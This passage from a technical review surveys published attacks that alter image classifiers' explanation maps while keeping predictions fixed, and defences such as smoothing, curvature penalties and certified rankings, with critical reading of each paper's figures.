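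Ghorbani and colleagues tested the attack on 512 correctly classified ImageNet pictures with SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. They attacked gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image. The predicted class never changed, and the network's confidence did not change much. To measure how much the maps changed, they counted how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 and calculated the rank correlation between the maps from before and after the attack. By both measures, the top-k and mass-centre attacks changed the maps about equally, and far more than random noise did. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to attack.

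Random noise also changes most of the top pixels without any attacker, which makes those measures harder to interpret. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved each pixel value up or down by 8 levels, on average under 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three kinds of map. By chance, only about 2% would stay in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so the noisy maps still resembled the originals. The overall shape of the maps changed much less. A count of top pixels therefore exaggerates how different two maps look, since importance that moves to a neighbouring pixel counts as lost.

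The distance moved by the centre of mass agreed best with the changes the researchers could see. The mass-centre attack was the strongest by that measure, as expected, since it maximises that distance. Its maps also looked the most different. The researchers gave only examples of the targeted version, because someone has to choose a region in each picture. In one example, the network correctly classified a trailer truck before and after the attack, but all three maps moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

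Influence functions explain a prediction by identifying the training images that mattered most to it, rather than by producing a map. They estimate how the loss on a test image would change if a given training image had been given more weight during training. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked these explanations with a single step of the gradient sign method, chosen to lower the influence of the three most influential training images. They used an Inception v3 network with only its last layer retrained, on 1,000 pictures of roses and sunflowers.

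At ε = 8, an average of only 2 of the 5 most influential training images stayed in the top five across 200 test pictures. The influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated, whereas random noise of about 10 levels left a rank correlation of 0.8. In one case the network became more confident that a picture showed a sunflower, but the most influential training images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses. The comparison with noise is more convincing here than it was for the maps, and it shows that the computed direction of the change matters. However, this network had only its last layer retrained, to separate two kinds of flower, so it is a much simpler case than a network trained from scratch on 1,000 classes.

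### Copying a chosen map

Dombrowski and colleagues went further and made the map match any picture they liked. In their best-known example, the map of an altered photograph spells out a sentence stating that someone has manipulated the explanation. They minimise a loss with two terms,

‖h(x + δ) − h_t‖² + γ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖²,

where h_t is the map the attacker wants, p is the vector of all class probabilities and γ sets the balance between the terms. The first term pulls the map toward the target. The second keeps the whole output in place, which is a stricter aim than keeping the class, because a monitor that tracks the network's confidence would see almost no change either.

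For most experiments the target was the map of another photograph, so a picture of a dog might end up with the map of a cat. They used VGG-16 and 100 randomly selected ImageNet pictures for each of six methods:

| Method | How it scores a pixel |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the output to the pixel |
| Gradient times input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient on the way from a baseline image |
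| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative parts set to zero on the way back through the network |
| LRP | Relevance divided among units, layer by layer |
| Pattern attribution | The gradient, with each weight multiplied by a learned pattern |

The attack worked on all six. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, every image kept its predicted class, and the median length of the change in the output vector was on the order of 0.001. Results were similar for AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and the attack also changed LRP maps on CIFAR-10.

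Dombrowski and colleagues set no budget ε. They compared the altered pictures with the originals afterwards, using SSIM, correlation and mean squared error, and found them very similar. The experiment therefore shows that barely visible changes can rewrite an explanation map, but it gives no success rate at 8/255 to compare with a robust accuracy. It also required between 500 and 4,000 steps per image and full access to the network.

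### A wrong class under an unchanged map

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, solved the third problem in the table. Their attack, ADV², first takes several hundred ordinary steps (for example, 400) toward a chosen wrong class. It then adds the map term to the loss and continues, searching for an image that the network still assigns to the wrong class but whose map matches that of the unaltered picture. For gradient maps they, too, had to smooth the ReLU.

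The tests used two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with 1,000 correctly classified pictures for each and randomly chosen target classes. Besides gradient maps, the attack targeted class activation maps, which show where the last convolutional layer responded to features of the predicted class. It also targeted two methods for finding the part of a picture the prediction depends on. MASK searches for that part separately in every picture, while RTS trains a second network to find it. The attack produced the chosen class in 96% to 100% of cases, about as often as PGD, and the networks assigned that class an average probability of at least 0.98.

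The maps produced after ADV² also stayed close to the originals. Zhang and colleagues measured this by overlap, the number of pixels highlighted in both maps divided by the number highlighted in either. The overlap with the original map was 0.21 after PGD and 0.65 after ADV² for MASK, and 0.29 and 0.93 for RTS. They counted a map as plausible when the overlap exceeded 0.5, a threshold taken from object detection. Two highlighted areas of equal size reach that threshold when they share two thirds of their pixels. ADV²'s average overlap was above 0.5 for all four kinds of map, though its advantage over PGD was fairly small on gradient maps.

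The researchers also attacked a competition-winning network that sorts pictures of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. The overlap was above 0.62 for every kind of map, and they could not tell the maps of attacked pictures from the originals by eye. A doctor who saw the lesion correctly highlighted would have no obvious reason to doubt the wrong diagnosis.

The same attack also works on time series, including heart recordings. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes a method that makes a classifier predict a chosen wrong class while the explanation stays close to the one for the original class. It concludes that a stable and plausible explanation is not evidence that the decision is trustworthy.

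### A single step without gradients

These attacks need the network's gradients, and most of them take hundreds of steps. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, describe one that needs only the network's predictions and explanation maps, together with a collection of pictures to draw on:

1. Find the class with the second-highest probability for the original picture, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
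2. From pictures of that class, take the one that the network classifies most confidently.
3. Compute its explanation map and select the pixel values with the highest positive scores.
4. Blend those values into the original picture at the same positions, using a small weight α for the cat and 1 − α for the dog.

The attack tries to give the explanation method features of the class that the network most confuses with the original. The procedure does not force the network's prediction to stay the same, but a small α makes a change unlikely. Confidence in the original class moved by less than 5% on average in most settings. With α = 0.06, a pixel value can change by up to 15 grey levels, almost four times the usual L∞ limit for ImageNet.

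Pesce and colleagues compared the attack with Gaussian noise. The table gives the change in DeepLIFT SHAP maps at α = 0.06. DeepLIFT SHAP is a version of DeepLIFT averaged over several reference images. Each figure is the total absolute change in the map as a percentage of the original map's total, so it can exceed 100%.

| Share of positive values blended in | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | Vision transformer, attack | Vision transformer, noise |
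|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.8% | 21.8% | 45.4% | 21.6% |
| 5% | 39.8% | 41.2% | 87.1% | 43.0% |
| 10% | 52.8% | 49.9% | 109.3% | 56.3% |
| 80% | 87.7% | 72.1% | 156.9% | 89.4% |

Pesce and colleagues conclude that their method significantly outperforms noise. This holds for the transformer, where the attack changed the map roughly twice as much as noise did in most settings. On ResNet-18, noise did slightly better when the attack blended in few values, and the attack led by only three points at 10%. The attack also altered the pictures slightly more than noise did, as measured by SSIM. A map that became grainier all over would also score highly, so a large total change does not show that the map now points to another part of the picture. The results suggest that transformer maps are easy to disturb without gradients, but they are only weak evidence of this for ResNet-18.

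### Moving the maps of CLIP

CLIP allows a different kind of map because it compares pictures with text. It cuts the picture into patches and represents each patch as a vector, so software can build a map by scoring each patch's similarity to the text of a class. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attack these maps with a method called X-Shift. Its loss makes some patches more similar to a text the attacker chooses, such as "ground", and the rest less similar. Other terms in the loss preserve the predicted class and keep the new map concentrated in a few places. The attack also limits how many pixels may change.

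The table gives the overlap between the top-scoring patches before and after the attack, calculated as in Zhang's experiment. A lower figure means the attack changed the map more. Flickr30k and MS-COCO are collections of captioned everyday photographs.

| Pictures | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.487 | 0.450 | 0.551 |
| MS-COCO | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.583 |
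| Flickr30k | 0.841 | 0.867 | 0.727 |

Even the lowest figure, 0.450, means that about 62% of the top patches stayed among the top patches, and on Flickr30k the share was between 84% and 93%. The attack moved part of the highlighted region in ImageNet pictures and very little of it in Flickr30k. Babadi and Karimipour write that the maps can be "arbitrarily manipulated", which these averages do not support. Their tables also lack a comparison with random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the movement required a computed perturbation.

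The evidence that the class stayed the same is weaker than it appears. No class probability changed by more than 0.004 on average in any of the nine settings, but similarly small changes can accompany a change of class. In a comparison on two MS-COCO examples, FGSM and PGD changed the predicted class although no probability moved by more than 0.0061, and in one case the largest change was no more than 0.0014. The probabilities in these tests are evidently so close together that a tiny change can alter their order. In the same comparison, X-Shift preserved the class in both examples with a budget of 4/255.

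Babadi and Karimipour also ran an experiment that removed parts of the loss. With only the class-preserving terms, the overlap was 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the full loss and 0.82 for the map term alone. By this measure, the map changed most when the loss had no term for changing it, although the patches ended up slightly less similar to the attacker's text. These results do not support Babadi and Karimipour's claim that the experiment proves every term is necessary.

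The paper describes the attacker as "grey-box", without access to the model's parameters. But the attack needs gradients computed through CLIP, which in practice requires the model's weights. CLIP's weights are public, so they are easy to get. Perturbations computed on one version of CLIP had a smaller effect on the others, with overlaps from 0.59 to 0.86.

### Who is harmed when the class is right?

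Most of the examples are medical. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses an explanation map to decide where to take a biopsy after a network correctly classifies a tissue image as malignant. If a perturbation has changed which area the map highlights, the doctor may sample the wrong place and harm the patient, even though the network's classification was correct. Babadi and Karimipour describe a radiologist who sees a correct diagnosis of pneumonia with the wrong part of the X-ray highlighted, doubts the diagnosis and delays treatment. Outside medicine, a lender may give a rejected applicant a false reason for the decision. Baniecki and Biecek also mention developers who use maps to find faults in a network and scientists who use them to look for new patterns in data.

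These cases are hypothetical and require an attacker with an unusual aim. Someone who can alter a scan could usually change the diagnosis itself, which would do more direct damage. Leaving the class unchanged makes sense mainly when somebody checks the class by other means but has no second source for the reason. Software that monitors predictions would then raise no alarm. The noise results suggest a more ordinary risk, that a user who attaches meaning to individual bright pixels can be misled even without an attacker.

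A model's owner has a clearer motive, such as hiding from a regulator that the model relies on race or sex, and can alter the model instead of its inputs. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) trained ImageNet networks further with a penalty that made their maps highlight the picture's border or another uninformative area. The maps were then misleading for many new, unaltered pictures, while accuracy fell by about two points. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) uses a similar method to test newer kinds of map. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) worked with tables of personal data and two methods that explain a prediction by feeding a model many artificial variants of the input. Its model detects these variants and answers them without bias, but judges real people by race or sex alone. All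 of these methods alter the model and work on unaltered inputs, whereas an explanation-manipulation attack leaves the model unchanged and has to compute a perturbation for each picture.

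## Why can the explanation move while the prediction stays, and can that be prevented?

A network's prediction depends on its class scores, while a gradient map depends on how those scores change when the pixels change slightly. Two nearly identical images can have the same scores but very different gradients. An attacker who wants to change the map without changing the prediction therefore looks for a nearby image with a different gradient and the same scores.

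### A kink between two pixels

The simplest example is again a score equal to the larger of two pixel values, g = max(x₁, x₂). The score is 1 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), which are an L2 distance of 0.014 apart, but the gradient map reverses from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Integrated gradients with a black baseline also reverse. The first pixel is brighter along the whole path from black to (1.00, 0.99), so it gets all the importance there. At the other point, the second pixel gets all the importance for the same reason.

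The map reverses because the score has a kink along the line x₁ = x₂. The table shows the effect of smoothing the kink with softplus.

| β | Map at (1.00, 0.99) | Map at (0.99, 1.00) | Score at both points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) | 1.688 |
| 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 1.064 |
| 100 | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) | 1.003 |
| No smoothing | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

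With β = 1, the map hardly changes, but the score is 1.688 instead of 1. Smoothing stabilizes the map by changing the function that the map describes.

### What the map's movement depends on

For a small perturbation δ, the change in the gradient of a score s is

∇s(x + δ) − ∇s(x) ≈ Hδ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry Hᵢⱼ measures how the slope for pixel i changes as pixel j changes. In the example with β = 1, the Hessian near the kink has 0.25 on the diagonal and −0.25 elsewhere. The perturbation (−0.01, 0.01) then changes the gradient by (−0.005, 0.005), as in the table.

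In the worked example, no perturbation could move the map because the score was linear and its Hessian was therefore zero. A perturbation can move the map only if the score's slope varies with the input, but any nonzero slope is enough for it to change the prediction.

Ghorbani and colleagues take the next simplest case, a weighted sum followed by a curved function, s = q(w · x). The relative change in each pixel's importance is (w · δ) · q″/q′. If δ = ε · sign(w), this change grows with the number of pixels, just as the shift in a linear score does. But it is the same for every pixel, so the whole map gets stronger or weaker but keeps its shape. Once the map is scaled to a total of 1, as in the group's attacks, it does not change. Shifting importance from one pixel to another requires at least two terms with different weights, as in the two-pixel example.

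They also analyse a network with one hidden layer whose units have weight vectors at right angles to one another. The direction that changes the map fastest is the weight vector of the unit whose contribution to the score curves most strongly. The direction that changes the score fastest combines all the units' weight vectors. These directions generally differ, so an attacker can disturb the map without changing the score as much as possible.

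To test this on real images, Ghorbani and colleagues computed the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a small convolutional network with softplus units and 73% accuracy. They call the directions orthogonal, but show the angles only as a histogram and give no average or range. Right angles would be unremarkable, because two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are usually within a degree or two of 90°. Such angles would mean that the two directions are unrelated, which is enough for an attack. Holding all ten class scores constant rules out at most ten independent directions for a small perturbation, and leaves more than 3,000 in which the map may still change.

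### A bound from curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues state this as a theorem about surfaces. All the images with the same score as an image p form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. If the gradient turns as the attacker moves along the surface, the surface must be curved. The principal curvatures measure how fast the perpendicular turns as the attacker moves along each of the surface's main directions.

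The theorem concerns the gradient scaled to length 1, h(p) = ∇g(p)/‖∇g(p)‖, and considers the part of the surface within some distance of p. It makes three assumptions:

- The network uses softplus with parameter β.
- That part of the surface is connected.
- The gradient's length stays above some positive minimum there.

For any other point p₀ on that part of the surface,

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀).

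Here λ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value, d is the length of the shortest path along the surface, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights.

The proof first bounds the Hessian by β times a constant computed from the weights. Dividing this bound by the gradient's minimum length gives a bound on the curvature, which is why the theorem needs that minimum. The curvature limits how fast the perpendicular can turn along a path, so the total change is at most the maximum curvature times the path length.

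In the two-pixel example with β = 1, the largest curvature is 0.71 and the path is 0.014 long. The bound is therefore 0.010, and the scaled map moves by 0.010. With β = 100, the bound is about 1.0 and the map moves by 0.84.

The bound does not protect an ordinary ReLU network, because the network's kinks correspond to an infinite β. It also compares only images with exactly the same score, but an attacker who needs to preserve just the class can leave this equal-score surface. The path along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between two images, so a perturbation that looks tiny may still have a large bound.

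### Is the network or the explanation method at fault?

Ghorbani's group defend the explanation method. They argue that a gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input, both before and after the attack, and that the maps differ because the network is fragile.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that much of a gradient map has little to do with real images. They assume that natural images lie on a surface, the data manifold, whose dimension d is far smaller than the dimension D of pixel space. Training determines how the scores change along this surface but not how they change in the D − d directions at right angles to it, which make up most of the directions in pixel space.

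They proved that for any classifier with bounded slopes, there is another that gives the same output on the whole manifold but has almost any gradient map one chooses. If map values are scaled to at most 0.5, the mean squared difference from the chosen map is at most d/D, where d is the number of ways the images can vary and D is the number of pixel values. If images with 3,072 pixel values varied in 30 ways, this upper bound would be about 0.01.

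Their example is a bank whose loan model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add 1,000 × (0.4 · income − taxes) to the model's formula without changing any applicant's score, because the expression in brackets is always zero. The gradient changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), so gender now looks negligible. Tanay and colleagues had used the same kind of addition to make a linear classifier fragile.

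Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the map that points away from the manifold. For both versions of the loan model, this leaves (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), so the discrimination is visible again. They report that maps projected this way are also significantly more robust in experiments. But nobody has a formula for the manifold of photographs, so it has to be estimated from examples. The theorem is also about what someone can do by altering a model. It proves that slopes in directions leading away from real images need not mean anything, but it doesn't prove that attacks on unaltered networks depend on those slopes.

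In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace manipulation and other failures to assumptions that users of explanation methods rarely see, such as the choice of baseline. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, even without an attacker.

Ghorbani's defence of the gradient is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know which parts of a picture mattered. At (1.00, 0.99), the gradient correctly gives the second pixel no importance, although that pixel is nearly as bright as the first and would determine the score instead after a change of 0.01. Researchers have also made maps harder to move by changing only the explanation method, and by changing only how they train the network, which counts against blaming either the method or the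 network alone.

### Smoothing the map

Dombrowski and colleagues propose β-smoothing, which keeps the ReLU network for predictions but replaces ReLU with softplus, with a β of about 1, to compute the explanation map. When they lowered β on manipulated images, the original map reappeared for all the explanation methods they had attacked.

SmoothGrad, an older method, averages the maps of many noisy copies of a picture. In the two-pixel example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an average map of (0.528, 0.472) at the first point and the reverse at the second. Dombrowski's group proved that, for a single ReLU unit, averaging over a suitable bell-shaped noise distribution is the same as β-smoothing. For deeper networks, they found only that the two methods produce similar-looking maps. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 gradient computations per picture, while β-smoothing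 needs one.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly. In tests with 100 targeted attacks, both kinds of smoothed map were considerably harder to manipulate than ordinary ones. The comparison for β-smoothing was slightly uneven, because attacks on five of the six methods ran for at most 500 steps with smoothing, compared with 1,500 steps for five of the six without it. The shorter runs probably don't explain the whole improvement, because SmoothGrad maps were about as hard to manipulate even though the attacks on them ran for 1,500 steps.

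A more basic objection is that a smoothed map explains a smoothed network, not the one that made the prediction. How much this matters depends on the network. For DenseNet-121, Dombrowski and colleagues had to start their attack at β = 30 instead of 10, because at smaller values the softplus map no longer resembled the ReLU map. At β = 1, the map for such a network presumably describes a different function. A developer can avoid the mismatch by training the network with softplus and using it for predictions as well.

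### Penalising curvature during training

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a follow-up from the same group, tests three changes to training: softplus in place of ReLU, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and a direct penalty on the size of the Hessian. Each made the maps more robust, and the combination worked best. The direct penalty greatly reduced the Hessian but barely changed the size of the weights, so it did not work merely by shrinking them. Networks trained without weight decay stayed below 86.5% accuracy.

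A Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has about 9.4 million entries, so researchers usually estimate its magnitude from the difference between the gradients at two nearby points.

A small change in an explanation map, measured by L2 distance, can replace most of the pixels a viewer would notice. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) shows two altered maps of one image. The map at a distance of 0.10 from the original kept 92% of the original's top 50 pixels, while the map at a distance of 0.07 kept 36%. Curvature bounds limit the distance but don't preserve the ranking, because two pixels with importances of 0.50 and 0.49 can swap places after a tiny change, however smooth the network is.

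*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces R2ET, a method that adds a second term to the training loss to widen the gap between the top pixels and the rest. The table shows the share of the top 50 pixels that stayed in the top 50 under an attack on the ranking. The MNIST network compares two digits instead of classifying one.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
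|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.5% | 59.0% |
| Weight decay | 64.2% | 59.1% |
| Softplus | 67.2% | 62.9% |
| Penalty on the estimated Hessian | 77.1% | 85.2% |
| One-step adversarial training against map attacks | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| R2ET, better of two versions | 78.0% | 85.7% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that penalising curvature is not enough. Their results on tables of personal data support this. On one census dataset, the penalty kept 87.1% of the top features in place, slightly fewer than ordinary training, while R2ET kept 92.1%. But on images, the penalty alone came within a point of R2ET. Weight decay and softplus, which had helped in the 2020 tests, made little difference.

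The choice of attack matters as much when testing explanations as when testing predictions. On a dataset of brain networks, an attack that maximised the squared change in the explanation map left 81.1% of an undefended model's top features in place, while an attack aimed at the feature ranking left 45.5%. A tester who used only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the stability of the model's explanations.

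Making inputs discrete is less promising. Ghorbani's group suggested that thermometer encoding, which does this, might protect explanation maps, but Athalye and colleagues found that it had defended predictions mainly by masking gradients.

### Guarantees for the top pixels

Some methods prove that a map can't change much. The simplest guarantee relies on a ReLU network being piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece. At (1.00, 0.99) in the two-pixel example, the nearest boundary between pieces is 0.007 away, so no smaller L2 perturbation can change the map.

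*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) adapts randomised smoothing, the voting method that certifies predictions, to explanations. For each noisy copy of a picture, the method ranks the values by gradient size and gives 1 to a fixed share at the top and 0 to the rest. A value's final importance is the share of copies in which it received a 1.

The guarantee compares two places in the ranking. Write h₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th largest importance, σ for the standard deviation of the noise and ρ for the L2 budget. If

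Φ(Φ⁻¹(h₍ᵢ₎) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h₍₂ₖ₋ᵢ₎,

then at least i of the top k values stay in the top k under every perturbation within the budget. Suppose k = 100, σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.03, and the 60th value has an importance of 0.80. The left-hand side is then about 0.595. If the 140th value has an importance below that, at least 60 of the top 100 are certain to stay.

This assumes exact averages, but estimating them accurately takes many copies. With the 50 copies suggested for SmoothGrad, the estimates for an ImageNet picture could be off by 0.395 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the guarantee useless. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduced the possible error to 0.031. Even then, plain SmoothGrad gave no meaningful guarantee, while the version with ones and zeros did.

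Their ImageNet tests allowed changes with an L2 size of up to 0.03, a hundredth of the 3.0 usually allowed for attacks on predictions. Values in a saved image file change by whole grey levels, so this limit allows a one-level change to at most 58 of the 150,528 values. The attacks in the last section changed the images far more than this, so the guarantee does not cover them.

### Sparse maps from adversarial training

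Adversarial training changes a network's saliency maps as well as its predictions. Networks trained against L∞ attacks tend to have sparse gradient maps, which concentrate the importance in fewer pixels and look less noisy. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* that this training penalises the absolute values of a network's gradient entries, which pushes small entries toward zero. It penalises the absolute weights of a linear classifier in the same way.

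They proved a version of this for two-class ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the training set and the network grow and the budget shrinks at suitable rates, training selects from the most accurate classifiers one that minimises the average L1 size of the gradient plus a measure of complexity. The proof uses a close variant of adversarial training and needs weight decay of comparable strength. The theorem does not cover ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 or ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but experiments with both followed the same pattern. L2 attacks penalise the gradient's Euclidean length instead of its L1 size, so the explanation predicts that training against them will not make the maps sparser, and in the experiments it did not.

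A sparse map can still be unstable. The maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the two-pixel example are as sparse as possible, yet a change of 0.01 per pixel turns one into the other. Levine and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training did not make maps robust.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured sparsity and stability separately. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels are equally important and close to 1 when a single pixel has all the importance. They measured stability with relative output stability, which is the largest ratio of the relative change in the map to the change in the class scores, over nearby images with the same predicted class. Lower values mean a more stable map. Their third network combines adversarial training with a Gaussian filter that blurs the activations after the first block of layers.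 The table gives the results for plain gradient maps. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Images | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | Clean accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
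| | Clean accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| ImageNette | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | Clean accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes maps sparser but can make them less stable when the prediction stays the same. The table clearly shows the increase in sparsity, at least for the two sets of smaller pictures. The result for stability depends on how they define it. Their measure divides the change in the map by the change in the network's scores. Adversarial training keeps the scores steadier, so this ratio can rise even if the map changes no more than before. The measure also uses relative changes, which are large for pixels with almost no importance, and a sparse map has many of those. When they added Gaussian noise to the pictures and compared the maps, those from adversarially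 trained networks were more stable than those from ordinary ones. Noise is a much weaker test than an attack, though, so this does not contradict Levine's finding.

Blurring improved output stability on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but hardly at all on CIFAR-10, and it never restored stability to the ordinary network's level. On ImageNette it also lowered clean accuracy by another four points.

Bhusal's group also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps from the three networks. On a five-point scale, average trust in the classification was 2.02 with maps from the ordinary network, 3.08 with adversarial training, and 3.14 with both adversarial training and blurring. In a direct comparison, 58% found the map from the network with both easiest to understand. These ratings measure how convincing a map looks, and a manipulated map can also look convincing.
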